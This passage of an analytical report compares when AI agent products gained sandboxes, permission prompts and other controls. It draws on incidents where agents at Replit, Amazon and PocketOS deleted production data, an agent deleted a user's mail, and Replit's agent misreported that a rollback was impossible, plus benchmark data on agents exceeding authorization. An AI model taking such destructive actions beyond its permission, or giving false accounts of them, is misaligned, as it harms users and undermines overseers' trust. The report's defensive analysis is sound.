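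Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and thought she knew the cause. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and her real inbox was too big to fit. The failure she described happens in four steps:

1. **The instruction enters the model's working text.** It sits there with the rest of the conversation, as a sentence like any other.
2. **The agent reads the mail.** The harness adds each message to the same text.
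3. **The text approaches its limit.** The harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a process known as compaction.
4. **The summary leaves out the instruction to wait.** The model now has a task about clearing an inbox and a tool that deletes mail, but nothing telling it to ask first.

Yue wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wondered whether she had missed one. In either case, her only protection for her mail was a written instruction, which worked only if the model retained and followed it.

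### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

Pirch and colleagues argue that all the written rules in agents like OpenClaw guide the model towards certain output, but only the model applies them, so later text can override them. An instruction can fail because the model loses it, misreads it, or gives more weight to something else.

A permission enforced outside the model works even if the model forgets an instruction. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, the model might still have requested the deletions after compaction, but the mail service would have refused them. A permission prompt attached to the delete tool would also have worked, because the harness shows it whether or not the model remembers to ask.

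The two also differ in how much people can learn from testing them. Yue's test inbox never filled the model's context window, so weeks of success there were weak evidence of how the agent would handle a larger inbox. A read-only login works the same way regardless of inbox size, so a test result from a small inbox also holds for a large one.

After the incident, the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show a plan and get approval before acting. This is probably better than an instruction in the chat, since OpenClaw adds relevant memories to the prompt when it handles a new request. But the rule is still only text, and the model could fail to follow it for the same reasons as before.

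OpenClaw's sandbox probably wouldn't have saved the mail either, since the messages were on a server that the agent had permission to use. Command approval might have helped, but only if the agent deleted the mail by running commands.

Soon afterwards, in test release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) greatly expanded the list of phrases that stop the agent. It added "please stop", "do not do that" and equivalents in several other languages, and made the program accept punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The release notes don't mention Yue, so the timing is the only link. These phrases are a real control because ordinary code recognises them and halts the agent without using the model. They work only when the message contains nothing else, so the agent may carry on if someone adds an explanation after the stop phrase.

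At a trade fair in Barcelona the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how people could safely delegate to such agents if a safety director at Meta had trouble. Yue blamed herself, but she knew what compaction was and how to kill a process, and most people who want help with their email know neither.

### Nvidia puts the agent in a box

Nvidia, the chipmaker, built NemoClaw, a set of external limits for OpenClaw. Its first code dates from 14 March 2026, 110 days after OpenClaw's. NemoClaw runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw inside a container, so the whole agent is in the sandbox, not just the commands it runs. The agent also can't change its own configuration, which matters because an agent that can edit its own permissions can remove the limits they set.

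A policy file sets which folders and internet addresses the agent can use. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the addresses allowed at the start, which include GitHub, the messaging service Telegram and two AI model providers. If the agent tries to contact any other address, a program called OpenShell intercepts the request and the user decides whether to allow it.

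Like other sandboxes, this does less to protect accounts. An agent with access to Telegram can still send an embarrassing message to the wrong person, and an agent can still delete mail if the user lets it reach a mail service.

In the spring of 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw, OpenClaw and two rivals, IronClaw and Nanobot. None withstood every attack. OpenClaw failed against all of them, while IronClaw, which its developers designed around security, failed against seven. The team blamed OpenClaw's result partly on its many features and partly on immature code that didn't yet do what its security documents described. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the test shows which weaknesses existed but not how often an attacker would succeed. The test also predates the August release.

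Nvidia has since extended these controls beyond OpenClaw. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, September 2026) describes the company's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with optional monitoring by the hardware. OpenClaw now lets users choose OpenShell as their sandbox, but they still have to turn it on.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

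Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The first version ran inside a full virtual machine, so the control lag was zero for the most obvious risk, damage to the user's files.

Anthropic made this decision because the product was for office workers. Claude Code's permission prompts are designed for developers who can judge a shell command, which most office workers can't do. Anthropic concluded that these users needed a boundary that was always on and didn't rely on their judgment.

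The virtual machine had its own operating system and could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stayed outside it. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it, so a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design had no such program, so nothing could exempt a command from running inside the virtual machine.

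Cowork also lets the user choose how the agent can use a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last option enforces the kind of limit Yue asked for, but on files rather than email. Anthropic notes that the virtual machine confines the agent to the chosen folder only until the user adds connectors, which link the agent to outside services.

Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine:

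- **The agent loop.** If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't even help the user find the fault. The loop now runs on the user's computer, while the code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.
- **Local connector programs.** These let Claude use other software on the same computer, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to inspect, they broke when it was updated, and some couldn't reach the software they were meant to connect to.

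Anthropic thinks moving the loop barely weakens security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network Claude's code can reach. That seems right for code, but moving the connector programs probably weakens security more, since each one is ordinary software with whatever access the user's computer gives it. Anthropic treats connectors like any other program the user might install and leaves it to companies to decide which ones their staff may run.

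Both changes fixed things that didn't work, so neither looks like a response to a rival. But they show how a strict boundary can loosen over time even when the company believes in it, because each exception makes the product more useful. Another drawback of the strict design was that companies' security monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Outsiders also found a way past Cowork's network limits, and Anthropic then closed it.

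### Muse and Dots

In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering personal agents to many more people. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's agent, in about six weeks. OpenAI, which now employs Steinberger, launched its Dots agents in September on its more expensive plans. On 2 December, according to Fortune, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

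At this scale, even rare mistakes affect many people. If one user in 10,000 had an experience like Yue's each month, an agent with 10 million users would cause 1,000 such incidents. Few of those users would have a computer they could run to, because the agent may be working on the company's servers.

The relevant controls for an agent that shops and sends messages are confirmation before each payment, a spending limit, and restrictions on which accounts it can use and what it can do in them. Whether controls lagged for Muse or Dots depends on which of these each product had on its first day. Sign-up figures and release dates alone don't show that, so neither product is yet evidence for or against the critics' charge.

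### Can competition explain the gap in a free project?

OpenClaw had no paying customers to lose by waiting, yet its agent had nearly unrestricted use of the computer before any limit was on by default. A gap between autonomy and permission controls can therefore appear without commercial competition, although competition could still widen it.

Open-source projects can compete for attention. IronClaw and Nanobot both appeared in the first two days of February, within a week of OpenClaw's final renaming, and OpenClaw's documentation now compares its security design with that of another rival, Hermes. But OpenClaw's sandbox was already optional on 9 January, before the project had much attention to defend, so competition probably does not explain that choice. Rivalry might help explain why the developers removed the prompts in April, but a simple dislike of prompts would explain it equally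 well.

Engineering difficulty explains part of the gap. OpenClaw's sandbox needs extra software such as Docker, which many home users don't have, so turning it on for everyone would have made the program harder to install. But this difficulty doesn't explain the missing prompts, which the project had already built and which need no extra software.

The most likely explanation is that users and developers both wanted an agent that did its work without frequent interruptions. In May, OpenClaw had about 30 times as many stars as the security-focused IronClaw. That ratio overstates the preference, since OpenClaw came out more than two months earlier and had many more features. Still, a company looking at those numbers would have had little reason to think stricter controls would attract users.

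Business customers may want tighter limits on agents than individuals do. When the OpenClaw project introduced its reviewed mode, it recommended the mode for companies while leaving individuals on the no-prompt default, and Anthropic gave companies control over which folders and connectors Cowork could use. A free project aimed at enthusiasts has no corporate buyer insisting on such limits. A developer with revenue at stake may therefore have more reason to build controls.

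## Accidents that led to new controls

Release dates don't show what prompted a control, but sometimes it seems to have been an accident. In three documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent reportedly deleted part of a company's production environment (the live systems and data that its customers or staff rely on), and a company then added a control.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was on his ninth day of building an app there when he found that the agent had deleted the app's database.

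The agent could change the app's code and its live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze and written "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in his instructions, according to Tom's Hardware. But the freeze was only text, like the instruction that failed to protect Summer Yue's inbox, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

By the agent's count, it wiped records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so it couldn't have looked up the answer. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demo and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

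A separate development database would have prevented the deletion. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data. Separating them was already standard practice elsewhere, but sharing one database had made changes simpler, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit post. That simplicity matters on a service for people who may never have managed a database.

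Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "Unacceptable" and said the company had started rolling out separate databases over the weekend. He also announced better rollback and a mode for planning without changing the code, according to Fortune (2025). The separation came first to new apps, as a beta, and only later to existing apps, which were more likely to have live customers, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*.

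Replit says in its current documentation that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. For most apps, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, this limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### Amazon and Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells. In mid-December 2025, a service in AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro in February 2026, citing four unnamed people.

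Engineers had reportedly let Kiro resolve a problem on its own, with more access than intended. Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the engineer involved had a role with "broader permissions than expected". Kiro then decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's account of the Financial Times report.

The incident apparently caused downtime but no data loss. Amazon says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says no customer contacted the company about the interruption, and it denies the newspaper's claim of a second incident.

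A role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and cloud companies have offered such roles for years. It is less clear whether AWS already required other people to approve changes. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* reports that significant changes normally needed approval from several people, but that Kiro's inherited permissions let it skip approval. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents.

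Amazon confirms that it added mandatory peer review for production access but doesn't say when, so the speed of its response is unknown. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

Amazon blames "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or through manual action. The role would indeed have let a person delete the environment too. But having that access didn't make deletion a sensible way to fix the problem, so Amazon's argument doesn't rule out a mistake by Kiro. The newspaper's account and Amazon's are compatible if Kiro made a bad decision and the role's permissions allowed it.

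Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week and tracked adoption closely. This is some evidence of pressure to adopt agents like Kiro quickly, but it doesn't show that the target led anyone to misconfigure the role.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. It hosted its database on Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

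The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It found a Railway access token on the developer's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the accident, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

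The deletion also appeared to erase the backups, so PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later recovered all the data. It kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway already had two controls that could have prevented the loss or made it trivial. One was the narrower token. The other was a 48-hour delay before Railway erased a volume that a customer had deleted through its website, in case the customer changed their mind. Deletions through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. Railway had also built a separate connection for agents, with short-lived access to projects the user selects, but nothing made the agent use it.

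Cursor's sandbox might also have helped. Its network limits could have blocked the request to Railway, depending on Crane's settings and whether anyone approved the request. The sandbox probably wouldn't have hidden the token, because it lets commands read most files on the computer.

On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, and gave the accident as the reason. The change therefore came within a week of the accident. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how customers choose tokens.

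TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. In his post, Crane accuses the industry of marketing AI safety "faster than it ships it". Railway had already shipped the control that was missing in this case, but only for people using its website.

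### How often agents exceed their authority

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and its count doesn't give an accident rate without the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

More reports appeared in the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation about Claude Code, and *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reported loss of a Swedish reality show's final cut. The reports show that accidents continue, but not whether the rate is rising or falling.

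A controlled test can at least produce a rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, began with 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, shopping, healthcare and software. They ran each task with four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3), at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses:

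*286 tasks × 4 models × 2 effort levels × 3 harnesses = 6,864 runs*

Each task comes with what the team calls an authorization contract, which contains the user's instruction, a description of success, and one or more actions that would go beyond the instruction. A run counts as "out of authorization" if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not it finishes the task or does any harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. If the agent posts a reply from the user's account, the run is out of authorization.

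| Runs | Share in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Highest combination (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Matched tasks with a prompt injection | 17.6% |
| Matched tasks with only ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
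| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent didn't consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |

The ordinary pressures include vague instructions, a shortcut around the permitted route, and more material than the model can keep track of. Yue suspected the last of these in her case. These pressures caused more trouble than deliberate attacks, possibly because developers have trained models harder against attacks than against overeagerness.

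The team built its tasks from situations in which an agent had already overstepped, so they are more tempting than average. The 19.2% therefore doesn't mean that one in five everyday tasks goes wrong. The team also left the forbidden actions technically possible, to measure the agent's behaviour without external controls. A product with a good sandbox or narrow permissions would block some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that 36.6% of the oversteps came from tasks where the action would cause no direct harm. The remaining oversteps, in about 12% of all runs, would have leaked data, lost money or done some other direct harm in real use.

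Other features of the test could make the rate too low. The judges looked only for the actions listed in each contract, and runs had a five-minute limit, so the test can't reveal problems that develop over days of work.

Agents that consulted the user had a lower rate even after the team adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, which seems to favour permission prompts. But agents may ask more often on easier or clearer tasks. The simulated user also always refused the forbidden actions, while real users get tired and approve things. The rate among agents that consulted the user was still 14.0%, since an agent can ask about one step and overstep on another.

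### Letting the agent make mistakes and undo them

Railway's fix made deletion reversible but didn't stop agents from deleting things. A study first released in April 2026 proposes something similar for files on a user's computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least partly permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

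The team found harm outside the project folder in 42% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks. In the other 58%, the harm was inside the project, where the default sandboxes in Codex and Cursor let an agent write freely.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS with three controls:

1. **Staging.** YoloFS holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.
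2. **Snapshots.** After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier version.
3. **Path permissions.** YoloFS asks the user when a command tries to open a sensitive location, whatever the command looks like. This covers actions that can't be undone, such as reading a private key.

A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job, but the original files were safe because the user hadn't accepted the changes.

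On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox, so YoloFS's main advantage over Codex is the ability to undo changes.

These are promising results from a small test. The same team designed the system and the tasks, and the projects in the damage test had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, the final review could become one more thing that users approve without reading. YoloFS protects only files on the computer, so it couldn't have restored Replit's database, Amazon's environment or Railway's storage volume, though its path permissions might have made PocketOS's agent ask before reading the token.

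### Do companies wait for harm?

The three accidents are consistent with companies adding controls only after something goes wrong. Replit began separating databases within two days of Lemkin's post, and Railway fixed its API within a week. The companies deserve credit for acting quickly, but their speed also suggests that these controls weren't especially hard to start building, so engineering difficulty is a poor excuse for not having them earlier.

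Railway had also had a warning. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS accident, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the API and lost production data. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway could recover it. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour safeguard applied only to the website and that API deletions were permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so Railway might have treated this as an ordinary user mistake, but an undo period would have helped whether a person or an agent deleted the volume.

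A more charitable reading is that companies learn what to control only by watching people use their products. Abdelwahab explains that Railway designed its API for scripts. Someone writing a script decides in advance what it will delete, whereas an agent decides as it goes and may not understand that a business depends on a volume. Abdelwahab calls the accident "one of the data points" that Railway is using to decide what to make safer next.

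Separate databases, narrow roles and delayed deletion were all familiar long before AI agents, so Replit, Amazon and Railway didn't need an accident to discover them. More likely, the accidents made these controls seem urgent. Other problems are harder to foresee, and a company could easily fail to predict that an agent would use a token it happened to find for an unrelated task. Similarly, Anthropic designed auto mode after seeing approval fatigue and overeager agents in its own staff's work.

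Publicity may have influenced Railway's response as much as harm did. The customer who lost data on 13 April got an explanation of the rules, but after Crane's post drew wide attention, Railway recovered PocketOS's data and changed the API. Two cases at one company can't establish a pattern, and the PocketOS accident was more alarming because an agent caused it. Still, if these decisions depend on publicity, accidents that get less attention may lead to no new controls. The AWS interruption might have stayed unknown outside Amazon if employees hadn't spoken to a newspaper.

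Any collection of accidents is also a biased sample, because it contains only cases in which controls were missing or failed. A prevented accident is rarely news. When Codex's sandbox stops a command from deleting someone's photographs, the user sees an error message and carries on. Railway's deletion delay did leave a minor record in a support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, where a customer was trying to recover a deleted volume. The reply explained that Railway still had the data and that a link in an email would restore it.

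A fairer test would start with a list of controls and check whether a known accident came before each one. Replit's separate databases and Railway's delay for API deletions would support the view that controls are added after accidents. Codex's Mac sandbox and Claude Cowork's virtual machine would count against it, because both were there at launch.

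## Release dates and documented controls compared across products

Some agents launched with a sandbox and others gained one months later. Four more coding tools help to show which order is more common: Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, Google Antigravity and Zed. (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people operate by typing commands.)

### Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI

On 25 June 2025, Google announced Gemini CLI, a free, open-source coding agent (Mullen and Salva, 2025). Willison (2025) noted that the three largest AI labs had now each released a coding agent.

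It isn't clear when Gemini CLI first had a sandbox. According to the *Gemini CLI release notes*, Google added "strict" profiles for the Mac sandbox on 25 February 2026, so a looser sandbox probably existed already, perhaps from launch. Google added built-in sandboxes for Linux in March and for Windows on 1 April.

The usual Mac profile is still fairly loose. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026), the profile confines writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and outgoing network connections. It would stop a faulty test from deleting the user's photographs, but an agent could still read a private key and send it elsewhere.

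Google has tightened other defaults. On 14 January 2026 it began treating each folder as untrusted until the user approves it, and in May it extended this check to runs with no user present. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Google ended Gemini CLI for individual consumers in June. Some business customers kept access. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is closed source, so outsiders can no longer check the controls by reading the code, the way Willison did with Codex on launch day.

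Copilot CLI is the command-line version of the coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub (2025) released it as a public preview on 25 September 2025. By 21 January 2026, it had a bypass mode, enabled with the flag `--allow-all` or `--yolo` (GitHub, 2026). According to GitHub's command reference, `--allow-all` lets the agent use any tool, folder or web address without asking. Autopilot, which lets the agent keep working without waiting for the user, became available to all users on 17 February, according to htekdev's *Every Build, Every Feature*. GitHub (2026) made the full release on 25 February.

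GitHub released the Copilot CLI sandbox as a preview on 2 June 2026, 250 days after the first preview of Copilot CLI and 97 days after its full release. GitHub (2026) explained that developers and companies need stronger guarantees "as Copilot takes more actions". Users have to turn the sandbox on, and at launch it covered only shell commands. But it worked on macOS, Linux and Windows from the first day, unlike the sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

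Copilot later loosened this control. Since 30 July 2026, turning off the prompts by giving Autopilot unconditional approval has also turned off the sandbox for that session, wherever bypass mode is allowed, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.77* (2026). Codex's Full Auto, by contrast, kept the sandbox on.

GitHub's July release let companies enforce sandbox settings on their staff's Macs and Windows computers. In September, GitHub (2026) began previewing a similar feature for Copilot in JetBrains code editors, where an administrator's restrictions override the user's settings.

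### Antigravity and Zed

Google (2025) introduced Antigravity, its other coding product, on 20 November 2025 as a platform for agents that plan and carry out tasks across a code editor, a command line and a browser. In *The Pulse*, Gergely (2026) describes a May 2026 redesign that split Antigravity into two applications.

Antigravity launched without a sandbox for its commands. DeepakNess reports in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that a later update added one, at first only on the Mac and off by default. DeepakNess welcomed the feature but turned it off because it kept prompting for the same repair command. In the forum thread *[BUG] Windows*, Linux users reported that commands failed because Antigravity tried to run Apple's sandbox program on their machines. Google released a new version in response. Bugs like these make a control less useful than its release date suggests,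 since people who turn a sandbox off in its first week may never try it again.

The settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* also shows the sandbox turned off and the agent set to ask for review before it uses tools. Google's *Antigravity CLI Changelog* lists a fix for a sandbox crash in version 1.0.2, so the command-line version had an optional sandbox almost from the start.

On 9 November 2026, Google made Antigravity's browser agent ask for approval before downloading a file, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*. That was 354 days after Google announced that Antigravity's agents could use a browser.

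Zed, a code editor from a company of the same name, turned on a sandbox for all users in version 1.14. By default, commands can't write outside the project or connect to the network. The agent can request more access, and the user sees what it requested and why.

Zed also blocks commands from writing to the folder where version control keeps a project's history, and the agent can't request an exception. This would have prevented the unwanted commit that a Cursor user complained about. It also partly answers the more general objection that sandboxes leave the project itself exposed. Codex also makes this folder read-only for sandboxed commands, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

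Zed's sandbox covers commands and web requests, but not the agent's file-editing tool or other companies' agents run inside Zed. On Windows, the sandbox works only through a Linux environment.

### Twelve products side by side

The table lists coding tools first, then browser agents and personal agents. Where dates differ by operating system, it gives the Mac date. The last column gives the lag until a control was first available, then until it was on by default. For browser agents, that control is an approval step before consequential actions rather than a sandbox.

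| Product | First autonomy feature | First bypass mode | First sandbox | First classifier approval | Latest known default | Control lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 17 Dec 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 | By 14 Oct 2025 | 29 May 2026 | Sandbox and classifier | At most 301 days; 316 days |
| Claude Code | 24 Feb 2025 | By 2 June 2025 | 20 Oct 2025 | 24 Mar 2026 | Classifier, sandbox off | 238 days; not reached |
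| Codex | 16 Apr 2025 | By Sept 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | Sandbox; user approves exceptions | 0; 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | Date unknown | By 25 Feb 2026 | None found | User approves actions | At most 245 days; unknown |
| Copilot CLI | 25 Sept 2025 | By 21 Jan 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Unclear | User approves actions, sandbox off | 250 days; not reached |
| Antigravity | 20 Nov 2025 | Date unknown | After launch | None found | User approves actions, sandbox off | Unknown; not reached |
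| Zed | Date unknown | Date unknown | Version 1.14 | None found | Sandbox; user approves exceptions | Unknown; unknown |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | None found | At launch (hosted computer) | None found | User approves sensitive actions | 0; 0 |
| Comet | 9 July 2025 | No approval step found | None found | None found | No approval step found (end of 2025) | At least 175 days |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 (partial) | None found | Aug 2026 | Classifier; user approves purchases | 0; 0 |
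| OpenClaw | 24 Nov 2025 | By early 2026 (default) | By 8 Jan 2026 | By end of May 2026 | No prompts, sandbox off | At most 45 days; not reached |
| Claude Cowork | At launch | None found | At launch | Late Oct 2026 | Virtual machine and classifier | 0; 0 |

"None found" means only that public documents don't describe the feature. Copilot CLI's classifier entry is unclear because NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.69-3* lists an experimental option for automatic approval, which may or may not use a second model. The comparison leaves out three other browser agents (OpenAI's Operator and Atlas, and Google's agent in Chrome), whose entries would be similar to ChatGPT agent's because each had some form of approval or supervision at launch. It also leaves out Muse and Dots because their launch controls are unclear.

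### Which came first, the sandbox or the bypass mode?

Only four of the seven coding tools have usable release dates for both a bypass mode and a sandbox. Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot CLI had the bypass mode first. Codex had the sandbox first, or possibly released the two together, since full access may be older than September 2025.

The order is less certain for the other products. Zed's bypass mode probably came before its sandbox, because Zed's announcement cites people already working in "YOLO mode" as one reason to build a sandbox. OpenClaw probably also ran commands without prompts before it had a sandbox, but for 45 days at most. Claude Cowork had its virtual machine from the start.

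The count depends a little on the definition of a bypass mode. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) counts Codex's Full Auto as one, although it only stopped asking for approval and kept the sandbox. By that definition, Codex released its bypass mode and its controls on the same day. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in presenting bypass modes as widespread and risky, but its list of bypass switches in five products matches the companies' own documents.

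Three out of four fits the critics' charge, but it is weak evidence of a general rule. If each company had decided the order by flipping a coin, at least three of the four would have released the bypass mode first about 31% of the time:

*(4 + 1) / 16 ≈ 0.31*

### Did later products have shorter lags?

Lags did not shorten steadily with later launches, although companies that launched later could learn from earlier products. In order of launch, the lags for the coding tools with usable dates were at most 301 days (Cursor), 238 days (Claude Code), 0 days (Codex), at most 245 days (Gemini CLI) and 250 days (Copilot CLI).

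Copilot CLI is the best evidence that companies don't always learn from a competitor's decision to add a sandbox. It launched without one, although Codex had offered a Mac sandbox for five months. Cursor and Claude Code released their sandboxes within four weeks of Copilot CLI's launch, but GitHub didn't release one until the following June, perhaps partly because it built for three operating systems at once.

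OpenClaw and Claude Cowork are more encouraging, because both launched later and had short lags or none. But they are different kinds of product from the coding tools. Comparing by launch date also favours recent products, because a product released a year ago can't yet have a two-year lag.

Classifier approval spread much faster than sandboxes. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw all introduced it within about ten weeks, between 24 March and the end of May 2026. Codex and Copilot CLI introduced their first sandboxes more than 13 months apart. Barbaste and colleagues saw the same change in the source code. In April they had described Codex as lacking the kind of classifier that Claude Code had, but by July they had to withdraw that distinction. They also found that Hermes, an open-source agent, has an optional classifier, and that its code includes a credit to Codex's version.

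Both controls reduce prompts, so demand for fewer interruptions alone doesn't explain the difference. A classifier is probably easier to copy, since it is another model call and works the same way on every operating system.

### The answer changes with the default

All seven coding tools now have a sandbox that users can turn on. Only Codex, Cursor and Zed clearly have it on by default. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Antigravity had it off by default in their most recent documentation, and Gemini CLI's default is uncertain.

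The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Claude Code offered a sandbox sooner after its first autonomy feature than Cursor did (238 days, compared with at most 301). But Cursor turned its sandbox on by default after 316 days, and Claude Code had not done so after more than 19 months.

Copilot CLI compares better if the lag is measured until the sandbox works on all three major operating systems. It met that standard in 250 days, and Gemini CLI did so in at most 280. Claude Code had not met it after 19 months, nor had Cursor after 17, because neither supported Windows directly.

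A sandbox that is off by default matters less if the user must still approve each action. Copilot CLI and Antigravity both require this approval by default, although approval fatigue weakens it as a control. Claude Code uses a classifier by default instead. OpenClaw is the only product in the table whose documented default has neither a sandbox nor any kind of approval for commands.

The critics' charge is therefore stronger when judged by default settings. Most of these companies caught up within a year by offering permission controls somewhere in their settings, but about half of the coding tools still lack controls that protect users who never open those settings.

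### What twelve products can show

Codex and Claude Cowork were autonomous agents released with their sandboxes ready, which is enough to show that the gap between autonomy and permission controls isn't inevitable. The long lags at Cursor, Anthropic and GitHub show that the gap isn't confined to one careless company.

The table covers only twelve products, chosen because they are prominent, so it can't show how common the gap is across the industry. It is hard to tell which way this selection biases the result. Prominent companies have more engineers and more critics, which should shorten their lags, but they may also feel more pressure to release quickly.

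The twelve products aren't independent. Eight developers made them, with three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Google. The classifiers in Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork came from work on Claude Code, so counting the three products as separate decisions would overstate the evidence.

The dates also vary in quality, and Zed's announcement of its sandbox is undated. Lags are easier to calculate for companies that keep careful public records, so a less open company can avoid an embarrassing figure by not publishing dates.

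### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers more products, though with less history for each. Staufer and colleagues used AI models with web search to find 95 candidates, then kept 30 that met three sets of criteria:

- **Agency.** The product had to work with little supervision, including at least three tool calls in a row, and be able to change things rather than just answer questions.
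- **Impact.** It needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain AI safety and transparency initiatives.
- **Practicality.** It had to be public, ready to use without programming, and suitable for general tasks.

The final requirement excluded GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI qualified because they can do other work by writing code. The 30 products were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

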